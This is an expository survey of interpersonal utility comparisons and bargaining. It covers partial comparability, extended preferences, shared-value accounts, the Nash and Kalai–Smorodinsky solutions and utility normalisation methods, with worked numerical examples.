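A group of two has a complete ranking of the usual kind only if it has an exchange rate between its members' utilities. Baucells and Shapley (2008), in *Multiperson utility*, study how these rates combine in larger groups. They assign preferences to every coalition of members and assume an extended Pareto rule: if two coalitions that share no members both prefer X to Y, so does their combined coalition.

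If Ann and Bob as a pair give Ann twice Bob's weight, and Bob and Carol as a pair give Bob three times Carol's, then Ann's weight must be six times Carol's. Baucells and Shapley call this a "no arbitrage" condition, since exchange rates between currencies have to fit together in the same way. *Coalition preferences with individual prospects* (Baucells and Samet, 2018) explains that if pairs with complete preferences link all the members, directly or through others, the whole group has complete preferences and maximises a weighted sum. A group of n people therefore needs only n − 1 such pairs.

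Baucells and Samet extend this to larger coalitions that overlap. If Ann, Bob and Carol have a complete ranking as a trio, and Carol and Dan have one as a pair, then all four have one as a group, because Carol's utility provides a common measure. The result requires that each person prefers some lottery to another while everyone else is indifferent between the two. Baucells and Shapley need a weaker condition on the members' utilities, but under that condition alone, two overlapping coalitions can have complete rankings while their union does not.

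### Ranges of weights

We may know something about the exchange rate without knowing it exactly. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, proposed a continuum of assumptions between full comparability and none. In his well-known example of the burning of Rome, we can be confident that the Emperor Nero gained less than all the other Romans lost together, even though we cannot match everyone's utilities exactly. If Nero gained 100 and a thousand others lost 10 each, his weight would have to be more than a hundred times theirs to reverse the judgement.

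In Sen's model, the weights on people's utilities can lie anywhere in a range, and one outcome is at least as good as another if its weighted total is at least as high for all weights in that range. The arithmetic is the same as for a range of weights on pay and free time, with people in place of attributes. The table applies this rule to three changes in Ann's and Bob's utilities.

| Ann's weight divided by Bob's | (+5, −2) | (+3, −2) | (+1, −3) |
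|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | Better | Better | Worse |
| 1/2 to 2 | Better | Unranked | Worse |
| 1/10 to 10 | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked |
| Any positive number | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked |

If the ratio is r, the change (+5, −2) is worth 5r − 2 in units of Bob's weight. This is 0.5 when r is 1/2 and 8 when r is 2, so the change is an improvement throughout the second row's range. The change (+3, −2) is worth −0.5 when r is 1/2 and 4 when r is 2, so it is unranked. With this range, a change that helps one person and harms the other is an improvement whenever the gain is at least twice the loss. The first row is ordinary utilitarianism with equal weights, and the last is the Pareto ranking.

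Sen argues that limited comparability is often enough for a decision. This is most plausible when many people lose heavily for the sake of a few, as in the Rome example. It is less plausible when two people can be compared only through a chain of others. If Ann's weight is between half and twice Bob's, and Bob's is between half and twice Carol's, then Ann's could be anything from a quarter of Carol's to four times it.

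The ends of the range are also hard to justify. Sen describes his method as "precisely articulating the exact extent of inexactness", but a limit of exactly 2 may be no easier to defend than a ratio of exactly 1. The choice of limits matters less than the choice of a single ratio, because moving a limit slightly usually creates or removes a gap in the ranking, while moving a single ratio can reverse a ranking. How to justify any range depends on where interpersonal comparisons come from.

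A group's ranking may also have gaps because people disagree about inequality, even if they agree on everyone's level of well-being. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) develop incomplete group rankings for such cases in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, with pandemic response and global environmental policy in mind.

### Approximate comparisons of well-being

Sen's ranges apply to utility functions that someone has already measured. Pivato's *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2010) starts instead from an incomplete ranking of the conditions people can be in. Each condition combines a physical state, such as health and wealth, with a psychological one, such as beliefs and desires. If Zara and her family are safe and healthy while Juan and his are suffering in a concentration camp, her condition ranks above his on any reasonable account of well-being.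 If their circumstances are about equally good, their conditions may be incomparable.

Such comparisons can settle a group decision without any exchange rate. Suppose a group uses maximin, and a policy would cost Zara some money and free Juan from the camp. If Zara would still be better off under the policy than Juan is now, the policy raises the level of whoever is worst off. The group doesn't need to know how much worse off Juan is now, or which of them would be better off under the policy.

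Pivato argues that everyone already makes comparisons of this kind between different minds. A person who remembers enjoying the piano less as a teenager is comparing two psychological states, and so is someone deciding whether to have therapy or get an education. The person's preferences change in these cases, so neither the earlier nor the later preferences can settle which state is better. These examples are good evidence that people can compare some psychological states, but weaker evidence that they can make comparisons involving strangers, because a person's past and future selves usually share their memories and resemble them much more closely than strangers do.

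He has also developed versions for other kinds of comparison. Pivato (2011), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains*, ranks changes in people's conditions, so one person's gain may be larger than another's even if nobody can say which of them is better off. *Risky social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* considers lotteries and separates two reasons a planner might be unable to compare people. Either some comparisons have no answer, or every comparison has an answer but the planner doesn't know it.

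Pivato suggests comparing very different people by linking many comparisons between similar ones. Each person judges accurately only among minds similar to their own, but the ranges of minds that different people can judge overlap. A chain of judgements can therefore connect very different minds if the judgements are consistent where the ranges overlap.

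## Comparing utilities across people by shared values

Sen's ranges of weights and Pivato's chains of judgements both start from comparisons between people that somebody has already made. People make such comparisons easily. In Richard Jeffrey's example, Adam and his sister Eve must share a can of soup. Adam loves clam chowder and finds tomatoes repulsive, while Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup and doesn't mind chowder. They choose the chowder because both are convinced that his preference is stronger.

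It is hard to say what justifies this conviction. Rossi (2006) points out in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons* that the children's choices are not enough to justify it, since even choices among lotteries fix each child's utilities only up to rescaling.

### Levels and gains

We can compare people's levels of well-being (who is better off) or their gains (who would benefit more from a change). *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) gives an example of each. Greaves and Lederman are both better off than the average slave in ancient Rome was. Someone who gives $5 to buy a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region loses far less than the child can expect to gain.

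Neither comparison implies the other. *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List 2002) adds a third comparison, whether someone is above or below a line that means the same for everyone, such as the line between pleasure and pain. How freely we may change people's utility scales determines which comparisons are meaningful.

| What we may change | Levels | Gains | Above or below the line |
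|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's zero and unit separately | No | No | No |
| Each person's zero separately, but the unit only for everyone at once | No | Yes | No |
| Each person's unit separately, but nobody's zero | No | No | Yes |
| Everyone's numbers at once, by any rule that keeps their order | Yes | No | No |
| Everyone's zero and unit at once | Yes | Yes | No |

Choices among lotteries leave us in the top row. List's third comparison, like the other two, would be enough for a group to satisfy Arrow's conditions.

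### What more evidence can settle

Economists have long doubted that utilities can be compared across people. William Stanley Jevons wrote that one mind might be a thousand times as susceptible as another, and that nobody could discover this if the difference affected all feelings equally. In 1932, Lionel Robbins argued that introspection does not let one person measure what goes on in another's mind.

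Harsanyi thought that we could compare people's utilities by observation. If two people behave alike in everything we can observe, including their expressions, he considered it bad science to suppose that they differ in some hidden way. We could then look for the general causes of people's preferences and use these to compare people who are not alike. In one of his examples, a worker accepts a lower wage than another for the same job. Harsanyi's explanation is that the first worker has a more robust physique and so loses less utility by working.

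Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, replies that this explanation does not need a comparison. Each worker's own preferences between work and wages already predict the lowest wage they would accept, and multiplying one worker's utilities by ten would not change the prediction. Rossi similarly argues that supposing nothing about how people's utilities compare is arguably simpler than supposing that people who behave alike have equal utilities, though the latter is simpler than supposing that they have unequal ones.

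List argues that comparisons of utility across people are not impossible just because the evidence does not settle them, though sceptics often conclude that they are. A comparison is *underdetermined* if the evidence is compatible with both it and its denial. It is *indeterminate* if, in addition, there is no fact about which is correct. Even if a comparison is indeterminate, people may have some other basis for making it.

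His model is translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined hearing speakers of an unknown language say "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and either translation can fit everything the speakers do if the translations of other expressions are adjusted to match. Quine thought there was no further fact about which is right. People still translate, because convention and simplicity favour one scheme.

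List describes two ways of making a similar selection for utilities. One is to assume that the same evidence, such as a facial expression or brain activity, indicates the same utility in everyone. Multiplying Ann's utilities by ten would then fit the evidence only if she showed a tenth as much of what she feels as other people do, which the assumption rules out.

The other way is to treat some circumstances as equally good for everyone. Suppose we give everyone a utility of 0 when they lack basic goods and 100 when they have plenty of them. If Ann is indifferent between her present life and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of plenty and deprivation otherwise, her utility is 60. If Bob is indifferent when the chance of plenty is 40 percent, his utility is 40 and he is worse off than Ann. We can also compare their gains, since both are measured on the same scale.

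This method yields exact numbers, but they depend on an assumption that nobody's choices can confirm. The assumption also seems wrong for people with different needs, since someone with a severe illness may need much more to live as well as a healthy person. List allows the reference amounts to differ between people, but whoever sets them needs some reason to think they leave two people equally well off.

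### Extended preferences

Harsanyi looked for such a reason in extended preferences, which rank being one person in one situation against being another person in another. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Makena prefers meat to fish, and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Makena may also have an extended preference between eating meat as Makena, with Makena's tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with Laurence's tastes.

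If her extended preferences cover lotteries and satisfy the usual axioms, a single utility function represents them all. Suppose it gives these values.

| | Eating meat | Eating fish |
|---|---|---|
| Being Makena | 10 | 6 |
| Being Laurence | 7 | 8 |

The 8 means that Makena is indifferent between being Laurence with fish and a fair coin toss between being herself with meat and herself with fish. By these numbers, Makena with meat is better off than Laurence with fish. Makena also gains 4 from getting her favourite dish, while Laurence gains only 1. Both comparisons are meaningful because all four numbers share a zero and a unit. Harsanyi then imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of being anyone in society, who would rank societies by their average utility.

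One might object that Makena cannot be Laurence, so there is nothing for her to prefer. Greaves and Lederman answer with a case from the philosopher John Perry. In a supermarket, Perry knows that someone is spilling sugar, but he straightens the sack in his own cart only when he realises that he is the one spilling it. People therefore have beliefs about who they are as well as about how the world is, and any account of these beliefs should cover preferences too. One such account treats the objects of preference as pairs of a possible world and a person in it. Makena's ordinary preference for meat compares pairs in which the person is always Makena. She need not pretend to have forgotten who she is, since people can prefer what they know to be false, as a sick person prefers to be well.

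Extended preferences therefore make sense, but it is unclear why anyone's should be authoritative. In *Contra el modelo del gusto*, the Spanish version of his 1991 essay *Against the taste model*, Griffin imagines a judge comparing the life of Socrates, who struggles to understand things and often fails, with the life of a Fool who enjoys each day's pleasures. The judge will prefer the life of whichever one shares the judge's tastes. Without personal tastes, the judge seems to have no basis for a preference.

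Harsanyi replied that everyone's preferences have the same general causes. Anyone with Socrates's biology and history would want what Socrates wants, so all fully informed judges should assign his life the same extended utility. Griffin answers that the judge is then only making a psychological estimate of how strongly Socrates wants things, not expressing a preference. Harsanyi's reply also doesn't guarantee that judges will agree, because a judge's ranking of the two lives has causes in the judge's own history. Two judges could agree about everything that made Socrates and the Fool what they are and still rank the lives differently.

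Greaves and Lederman also deny that informed and rational people would all have the same extended preferences, at least if "informed and rational" has its usual, fairly minimal meaning. A theory must then combine different people's extended preferences, which raises the problems of group ranking all over again. Even leaving this aside, they argue that any theory of this kind has to accept one of three costs:

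- It contradicts some people's preferences about their own lives, as it would if Laurence preferred fish but other people's preferences about being Laurence put meat first.
- It leaves a great many comparisons between people unsettled.
- It makes what is better for a person depend on preferences in a holistic and ungrounded way, which they call "deeply unattractive".

They conclude that anyone who equates well-being with the satisfaction of preferences should look for another basis for comparison.

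The legal theorist Matthew Adler has revised Harsanyi's method to avoid two other problems, described in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* (Gandjour, 2024). First, suppose five people have incomes from $20,000 to $100,000, in steps of $20,000. An observer who cares equally about all five may be indifferent between being the poorest and being the richest, because the distribution is the same either way, even though the poorest person is surely worse off. Second, if a birth date is part of what makes people who they are, an observer born in 1980 may be unable to imagine becoming someone born in the first century BC.

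Adler's observer ranks outcomes for a person out of sympathy with that person, without imagining becoming them, and considers the person's own preferences without treating them as decisive. Greaves and Lederman object that when two different people are involved, the observer is no longer expressing a preference but judging that one of them is better off. Anyone who defines well-being by preferences cannot rely on such a judgement. Others can accept Adler's revision, but they then have to say what the sympathetic observer should look for in a life.

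### A common list of values

Griffin's answer is a list of things that make any human life go better. He opposes what he calls the taste model, on which things are valuable because people desire them. The model suits a preference for pears over apples, where the person simply likes pears more. But suppose someone always wants to be the centre of attention, and still wants this after fifteen years of psychoanalysis and despite knowing how much it offends others. This person knows all the relevant facts and the desire remains, yet it is doubtful that satisfying it would improve their life. *The Status of Well-Being* (Scanlon 1996) gives a simpler case, in which someone wants a distant star to have a certain chemical composition, but their life is no better if it does.

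The strength of a desire is also a poor guide to how much someone would benefit. One person passionately wants the last piece of cake, and another says only that a piece might be nice. The difference may show only that the second person was brought up to be discreet.

Griffin's list has five entries:

- accomplishment, by which he means the kind of achievement that gives a life weight and keeps it from being wasted
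- the components of a properly human existence, which are autonomy, liberty and a minimum of material goods
- understanding
- enjoyment
- close personal relationships

He does not insist on these exact entries. The values are the same for everyone, but people differ in how far they can realise them. A depressed person may enjoy very little, and someone with a discriminating palate may enjoy a fine wine more than others would. To compare two people, a judge therefore needs the list, general knowledge of human nature, and information about both people.

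The judge can ask how much accomplishment, enjoyment and so on each life contains, without having to imagine being Socrates or the Fool. Words such as "much" and "little" already place each person on a scale for human lives in general, so the judge doesn't need to convert one person's private scale into another's.

Griffin thinks the value of a life is a quantity, even though no single value on the list measures all the others. A judge without exact weights could still reach a partial ranking of lives.

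| Life | Accomplishment | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Socrates | 9 | 3 |
| The Fool | 2 | 8 |
| A prisoner | 1 | 1 |

Socrates and the Fool are both better off than the prisoner, whatever the weights. If the weight on accomplishment can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, Socrates's total lies between 4.8 and 6.6 and the Fool's between 4.4 and 6.2. The judge cannot rank the two, because the Fool's total is higher at a weight of 0.3 and Socrates's is higher at 0.6. Gains can be compared in the same way. Three more points on both values for the prisoner is a larger gain than one more point on both for the Fool. The arithmetic is the same as for jobs with several attributes, but here a score of 3 must mean the same for everyone, which a common list of values is supposed to ensure.

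### Values that interpretation already assumes

Davidson also bases comparisons on shared values, but he thinks they enter at an earlier stage. In his example, a judge has a house to sell, and two people want it. He argues that she cannot fully separate finding out what each of them wants from comparing their desires, because she cannot work out what other people want without using her own values.

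He begins with beliefs. Someone who has a belief about disease, even a false one, must have some true beliefs about what disease is, or there would be no reason to think the belief was about disease. An interpreter therefore has to read other people as mostly consistent and as agreeing with her about a good deal. She can identify their mistakes only against that background. The same is true of values. She has to presume that similar causes lead others to similar evaluations, though other evidence often overrides the presumption in particular cases. If a translation made someone seem to welcome hunger and humiliation and dread every kindness, she would first suspect that the translation was wrong.

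So by the time the judge knows what the two buyers want, she has already related their preferences to her own. Davidson regards this as an unchosen condition of understanding anyone, not as a scientific hypothesis or moral advice to be generous. The judge compares people's preferences, either as they are or as they would be with better information. The account supplies no numbers, and Davidson says we should not expect a general method for hard cases.

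Rossi accepts that an interpreter has to treat Adam's preferences as fairly consistent, directed at intelligible things, and stronger or weaker than one another. But none of this requires her to compare their strength with that of Eve's preferences. Davidson himself grants that we could rescale a person's utilities and explain their behaviour just as well. Gandjour describes a similar objection by Ruth Weintraub, who argues that interpretation only forces us to put everyone on a scale of the same length, which does not show how intense anyone's preferences are.

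In a later paper, which Gandjour also discusses, Rossi tried to close the gap. Rossi argues that when we interpret people, we believe they would form the same preferences in the same circumstances. If that belief is justified, we can compare the strength of their preferences. Gandjour objects that people are usually in different circumstances, and that Rossi's principle then lets us compare only ratios. We might learn that Adam wants chowder three times as much as bread and that Eve wants it twice as much, but not which of them wants chowder more.

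Davidson's argument may still support rough comparisons. Suppose a man screams and snatches his hand out of a fire. An interpreter who thought his preference was as mild as her own for tea over cocoa would seem to have misunderstood him. Rossi could reply that the scream shows only how the man ranks pain among his own concerns. But then the man's whole mental life could be a thousand times fainter than the interpreter's, and it is not obvious that she could believe this and still think he is in pain. The comparisons would be too rough to establish whether Adam's preference is twice or three times as strong as Eve's.

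Griffin objects instead that interpretation guarantees too few shared values. Two people must both care about things like avoiding pain to understand each other at all, but many people live their whole lives without any concept of accomplishment. Comparing Socrates with the Fool requires less basic values like accomplishment. Griffin's longer list of values therefore allows more comparisons than Davidson's argument does, but people can reject parts of it and still understand each other perfectly well.

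### Standards for moral claims

Scanlon (1975) thinks the right comparison depends on what we need it for. In *Preference and urgency*, he considers how to decide whose claim on others is most urgent. He calls a standard subjective if it relies only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. He argues that subjective standards conflict strongly with our intuitions. Suppose Ann would go hungry to pay for a better clarinet. By her own preferences, help with the clarinet is worth more to her than help with food, but few people would think she has a stronger claim on them for the clarinet than for food.

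In his 1996 lecture, Scanlon argues that ideas about what people owe one another shape the standards we use in moral argument. His main examples come from political philosophy. John Rawls compares people by their primary goods, which are income and wealth, powers and liberties, and the social bases of self-respect. Sen compares them by their capabilities, such as the ability to be healthy or take part in social life. People with very different tastes can accept standards like these, because money, liberty and health are useful in almost any kind of life.

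Such standards leave out a great deal. One person may be much happier and more successful than another who has the same primary goods. Scanlon does not see this as a defect, because the standards measure only what social institutions are responsible for providing. He thinks we can also roughly compare well-being in the wider sense, but that people seldom need the concept of well-being when they think about their own lives.

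Income alone gives each person a number, but a standard that combines income with liberty and self-respect does so only if someone decides how much of one makes up for a lack of another. Without such weights, the standard gives only a partial ranking, as a list of values does.

### Disagreement and paternalism

People disagree about what makes a life good, and someone who doesn't value accomplishment may ask why a comparison that includes it should affect what they receive. Griffin thinks such a person has failed to understand something. He thinks people could in principle come to agree, but accepts that in practice a liberal society will always contain disagreement.

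Griffin's solution is to use different measures for different purposes. A parent may know that one child would waste a gift of money, and can take this into account. A government could not learn as much about every citizen without intolerable intrusion, and its main task is to maintain institutions within which people lead their own lives. It should therefore use a narrower measure, such as Rawls's primary goods. Griffin's view is thus much closer to Scanlon's in public policy than in private life.

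A common list of values also seems to invite paternalism, since it lets a judge say that people would be better off without what they want. Economists rely on actual preferences partly to avoid this. Griffin replies that these economists confuse respecting people's autonomy with measuring how well their lives go, since people often get what they want and find themselves no better off. Autonomy is also on his list, so forcing a supposedly better life on someone makes that life worse in one respect. This only partly guards against paternalism, because a large enough gain in other values could outweigh the loss. A stronger reply is that knowing what would be better for someone does not by itself give anyone the right to impose it.

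Comparing people by the strength of their preferences would not avoid value judgements either. In his 1991 essay *The moral basis of interpersonal comparisons*, Scanlon sees no general problem about whether we can compare people's happiness or well-being. He thinks the problem comes from assuming that comparisons used in social policy must not reflect any values. Rossi takes a similar view of the two children. Adam and Eve may believe they are measuring preferences when they are judging whose preference is more important to satisfy, or looking for an outcome both can accept as fair.

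Relying openly on moral standards risks circular reasoning. If we adopt a standard because it agrees with our views about which claims are urgent, we cannot then use it as independent support for those views. Scanlon recognised this risk in 1975, when he wrote that the reasons for using objective standards seemed inconclusive and possibly circular.

### Conflicts among shared values

People who accept the same list of values may still be unable to use it in some cases. Someone who lives for pleasure and someone who lives for understanding might both come to think that the best life includes some of each, but not know in what proportion. Griffin believes that careful thought about the nature of each value can often settle such questions, but he accepts that two outlooks may have merits so different that they cannot be ranked.

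Incomparability within one person's life then leads to incomparability between people. If careers in law and music are incomparable in how much they contribute to a good life, then how well off a lawyer and a musician are may also be incomparable, even if their lives are otherwise alike and everyone agrees about which values matter. Thoma's (2026) argument about imprecise welfare has a similar consequence. If it is indeterminate how good a small flat near work is for someone, it may also be indeterminate whether that person is better off than a neighbour.

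More evidence about the two people would not remove this kind of gap, but the gap affects only some comparisons. The prisoner is worse off than Socrates and the Fool at every weight. When a decision requires the other comparisons too, people can settle on exact weights by convention. A health service might do this for length and quality of life because it has to rank its patients. The resulting numbers would reflect its choice of weights, and another health service could choose different ones without making a mistake.

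## Bargaining and rescaling between agents with different values

Shared values support some comparisons between people, but Ann and Bob can plan an evening together even if nobody can say which of them cares more. They can bargain, using a rule whose result doesn't depend on how either scales their utilities, or they can rescale both sets of utilities to a common spread and add them up.

### Nash's solution

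The concert has utility 10 for Ann and 2 for Bob, and the film has 4 for Ann and 6 for Bob. If they can't agree, they both stay at home and each gets utility 0. The *feasible set* contains every pair of utilities they could reach by agreement, and the *disagreement point* is the pair they get if they don't agree, here (0, 0). Ann and Bob may also draw lots. If the concert has probability p and the film 1 − p, Ann's expected utility is 4 + 6p and Bob's is 6 − 4p.

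In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed four axioms for choosing an agreement.

- **Efficiency.** No other feasible agreement is better for one person and at least as good for the other.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping the two people would leave the problem unchanged, they get equal utilities.
- **Scale invariance.** Changing the zero or unit of someone's utility doesn't change the agreement.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Removing agreements that were not chosen doesn't change the choice.

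The last axiom shares its name with Arrow's condition but concerns which options are available. As *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains, only one rule satisfies all four axioms. It maximises the product of the two people's gains,

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are their utilities under the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities without one. For Ann and Bob, the product (4 + 6p)(6 − 4p) is highest when p = 5/12. Ann then expects 6.5 and Bob about 4.33.

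The example also shows why the axioms lead to a product. Dividing Ann's utilities by 6.5 and Bob's by 4.33 turns the proposed agreement into (1, 1), the concert into about (1.54, 0.46) and the film into about (0.62, 1.38). Each pair adds up to 2. In a larger problem where every non-negative pair with a sum of at most 2 is feasible, the solution is (1, 1) by symmetry and efficiency. Removing the pairs that Ann and Bob can't reach leaves (1, 1) available, so by independence it is still the solution. By scale invariance, the proposed agreement is therefore also the solution in the original utilities.

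Multiplying Bob's utilities by ten multiplies the product by ten at every value of p, so the same lottery still maximizes it. But the option with the highest total changes from the concert to the film.

Bargaining does imply an exchange rate between utilities. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points out that every efficient agreement maximises some weighted sum of utilities, the form that Harsanyi's theorem requires. In this example, each unit of Bob's utility counts for 1.5 units of Ann's, so the concert and the film both have a weighted sum of 13. But this rate depends on the available options, so it isn't evidence of how much either person would benefit.

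### The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

Independence of irrelevant alternatives can look unfair. Suppose the concert is nearly sold out, and Ann and Bob can get at most a 50 percent chance of tickets. Ann's best possible agreement is now worth 7 instead of 10, but Nash's solution doesn't change, because it never gave the concert more than a 5/12 chance. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) quotes William Thomson's question about such cases: "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?"

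Giving two people more possible agreements can make one of them worse off under Nash's solution. In an example in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017), enlarging the feasible set changes their utilities from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.65).

In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced independence with a monotonicity axiom that rules out such losses. Their rule picks the efficient agreement that gives both people the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

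(u₁ − d₁)/(b₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(b₂ − d₂),

where b₁ and b₂ are the most each person could get from an agreement that the other would accept. These are 10 for Ann and 6 for Bob, so (4 + 6p)/10 must equal (6 − 4p)/6. The solution is p = 9/19, with payoffs of about 6.84 and 4.11, or 68 percent of each person's maximum. Multiplying Bob's utilities by ten changes neither fraction. If the chance of tickets is limited to 50 percent, the concert's probability falls from 47 to 28 percent.

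### Threats

Both rules favour people who have good alternatives to an agreement. If Ann could spend the evening with a friend instead, which would give her a utility of 4, the disagreement point would be (4, 0). Nash's solution would then give the concert a probability of 3/4, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would give it 3/5.

A person can also gain by making disagreement worse for the other. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* distinguishes an ordinary disagreement point, where everyone simply pursues their own aims, from a threat point, where everyone chooses the action that will get them the best bargain. Suppose Bob can spoil Ann's evening at home, but makes himself somewhat worse off by doing so. This threat moves the disagreement point to (−4, −1). Nash's solution then gives the concert a probability of only 5/24, or about 21 percent, even though Bob never carries out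 the threat. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is less sensitive here and gives it 43 percent.

This may be a realistic prediction of how people bargain, but it is hard to defend as a standard of fairness. Bob gets a better evening only because he can ruin Ann's.

### Bargainers with gaps in their preferences

Suppose Bob can't rank the concert against the film because he has a second utility function, on which they are worth 5 and 3. Both people prefer the concert on this function, so Nash's solution gives it for certain. On his first function it gives the concert a probability of 5/12, and on averages of the two it can give any probability in between. The theory therefore limits the concert's probability to the range from 5/12 to 1 but doesn't select a value within it.

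Carlier and Dana (2012), in *Pareto optima and equilibria when preferences are incompletely known*, prove a related result for markets in which each trader has a family of utility functions. Under certain conditions, the efficient allocations are exactly those that are efficient for some choice of one function from each trader's family. The disagreement point can be unclear too. *On two solution concepts in a class of multicriteria games* (2014) is about players who care about several criteria. The worst result that an opponent can force on such a player may not be unique, and may differ from the best result that the player can guarantee.

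Bonatti, Faella and Sauro (2014), in *Partial Preferences for Mediated Bargaining*, suggest that a software agent acting for someone with incomplete preferences should return a shortlist instead of one best offer, and leave the final choice to the person. In their example, someone can't rank a $20 piano class for three people against a $35 individual lesson with a different teacher, and wants to take trial lessons first. The paper's axioms include a version of Negative Dominance, which limits the use of lotteries as compromises between agreements that the person can't rank against walking away.

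Nakada and Nakamura study bargaining in which each person's own preferences are complete but the ranking of agreements is not. Such gaps can arise when an arbitrator is unsure how much bargaining power each person has. With the disagreement point at zero, a weighted Nash solution maximises u₁ʷu₂¹⁻ʷ, and equal weights give Nash's original solution. If the arbitrator allows a range of weights, one agreement beats another only if its weighted product is higher for every weight in the range. With Ann's weight between 0.4 and 0.6, any probability of the concert from 20 to 63 percent is acceptable. Nakada and Nakamura prove that such a "coarse" solution always includes the choice of some weighted Nash solution, and they compare this with Aumann's result about single utility functions.

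The coarse solutions need a weaker form of independence. Suppose an arbitrator accepts both an equal agreement and an unequal one that is incomparable to it. If an improved version of the equal agreement becomes available, it should replace only the original equal agreement, just as the better-paid law career replaced the original law career but not the music career. The usual version of independence for rules that can select several agreements forbids this, because it requires the arbitrator to keep both original agreements or drop both.

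Some bargainers know which way they want an agreement to change but can't put numbers on their preferences. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) proves that a mediator who learns only these directions cannot always find either the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. It proposes a different procedure, which uses the directions to track how far each bargainer is from their preferred outcome.

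### Rescaling utilities and adding them

Both classic solutions make Ann and Bob draw lots. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, objects that no group with a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function could strictly prefer a lottery to both of its prizes, because the lottery's expected utility lies between the utilities of the prizes. He instead sets each person's utility to 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at their best agreement, then chooses the option with the highest sum. The concert scores 1 + 2/6 = 1.33 and the film scores 0.4 + 1 = 1.40, so Ann and Bob go to the film without drawing lots.

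This conflicts with Diamond's view that a group may prefer to toss a coin to decide who gets a kidney. Peitler thinks the intuition depends on things the theory should set aside, such as the pleasure of taking part in a public draw, the need to break ties, or the fear of a biased arbitrator. Without these, a secret coin toss would have no special merit, though Diamond would presumably disagree.

Peitler's method is a form of *range normalisation*, the rescaling from 0 to 1 that came up as a way around Arrow's theorem. *Variance normalisation* gives everyone the same variance, a measure of how widely the utilities are spread around their average. The formulas are

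range: (u(x) − lowest utility) / (highest utility − lowest utility)

variance: (u(x) − average utility) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Both remove any arbitrary choice of zero and unit, so multiplying Bob's utilities by ten has no effect.

The table shows the results of both methods for the concert, the film and staying at home, with equal weight on each option. It then adds a karaoke night, which has utility 0 for Ann and −1 for Bob.

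| Method and options | Concert | Film |
|---|---|---|
| Range, three options | 1.33 | 1.40 |
| Variance, three options | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| Range, with karaoke | 1.43 | 1.40 |
| Variance, with karaoke | 1.68 | 1.71 |

Nobody would choose karaoke, but adding it makes range normalisation switch from the film to the concert. Bob's range grows from 6 to 7, so each of his original units counts for less. Variance normalisation still selects the film, but would switch if karaoke had utility −2 for Bob. Neither bargaining solution would change, because neither person prefers karaoke to staying at home.

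### The case for variance

Sen doubted that range normalisation was especially fair, since one could just as well set the worst option to 0 and the sum of a person's utilities to 1. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, reply that one can judge these methods by whether they give everyone an equal say. They mainly discuss someone who is unsure which moral theory is correct and needs to put the theories on a common scale, but comparing different people's utilities is a problem of the same form.

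One of their examples shows how range normalisation can fail. A woman has 1 percent confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99 percent confidence in a form of utilitarianism that limits how good or bad outcomes can be. The lower limit is ten billion lives of agony. After range normalisation, telling a lie is as bad on the first theory as those ten billion lives are on the second. She therefore may not lie to a murderer to save her family, and the same would hold if her confidence in the first theory were far below 1 percent. Range normalisation uses only each theory's extremes, so it gives too much influence to a theory that sorts nearly everything into two classes.

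Their first formal argument treats a utility function as a point in space, with one coordinate for each option. A function that is indifferent between all options lies on the diagonal, where all the coordinates are equal, and it has no influence on the total. The further a function lies from the diagonal, the more say it has. In ordinary geometry this distance is

√((u(x₁) − m)² + … + (u(xₙ) − m)²),

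where m is the average utility. The distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal variances. With the original three options, Ann's distance is about 7.1 and Bob's is 4.3, so Bob's utilities have to grow relative to Ann's.

Other definitions of distance support other methods. Measuring distance by the largest difference in any coordinate leads to range normalisation, and adding up the absolute differences leads to a third method, based on average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors prefer ordinary distance because it treats all directions alike, but they accept that this reason isn't conclusive.

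Their second argument uses voting power. Suppose we give a little extra weight to one utility function, knowing nothing about how much weight the others have. This may change the decision and so increase expected utility by that function's measure. Only variance normalisation makes this increase the same for every function on the normalised scale. If we count only the chance of changing the decision, not how much the change matters, we get a method based on the average difference between two options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively choose variance because it is the only method that both arguments support.

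### Which options count?

Applying these methods separately to each decision causes further problems. If Ann and Bob have only two options and disagree about them, both methods always produce a tie, however much is at stake for either. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also prove that normalising each decision separately can lead to cycles.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend normalising once, over all the options that might ever arise, weighting each by its probability of arising, as judged before any evidence came in. Ann's preferences could then count for more in some decisions and Bob's in others. But nobody knows all the possible options or their probabilities, and two people may reasonably disagree about them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this difficulty because they want a standard of correct choice, not a procedure, but it is a bigger concern for someone trying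 to settle an actual dispute.

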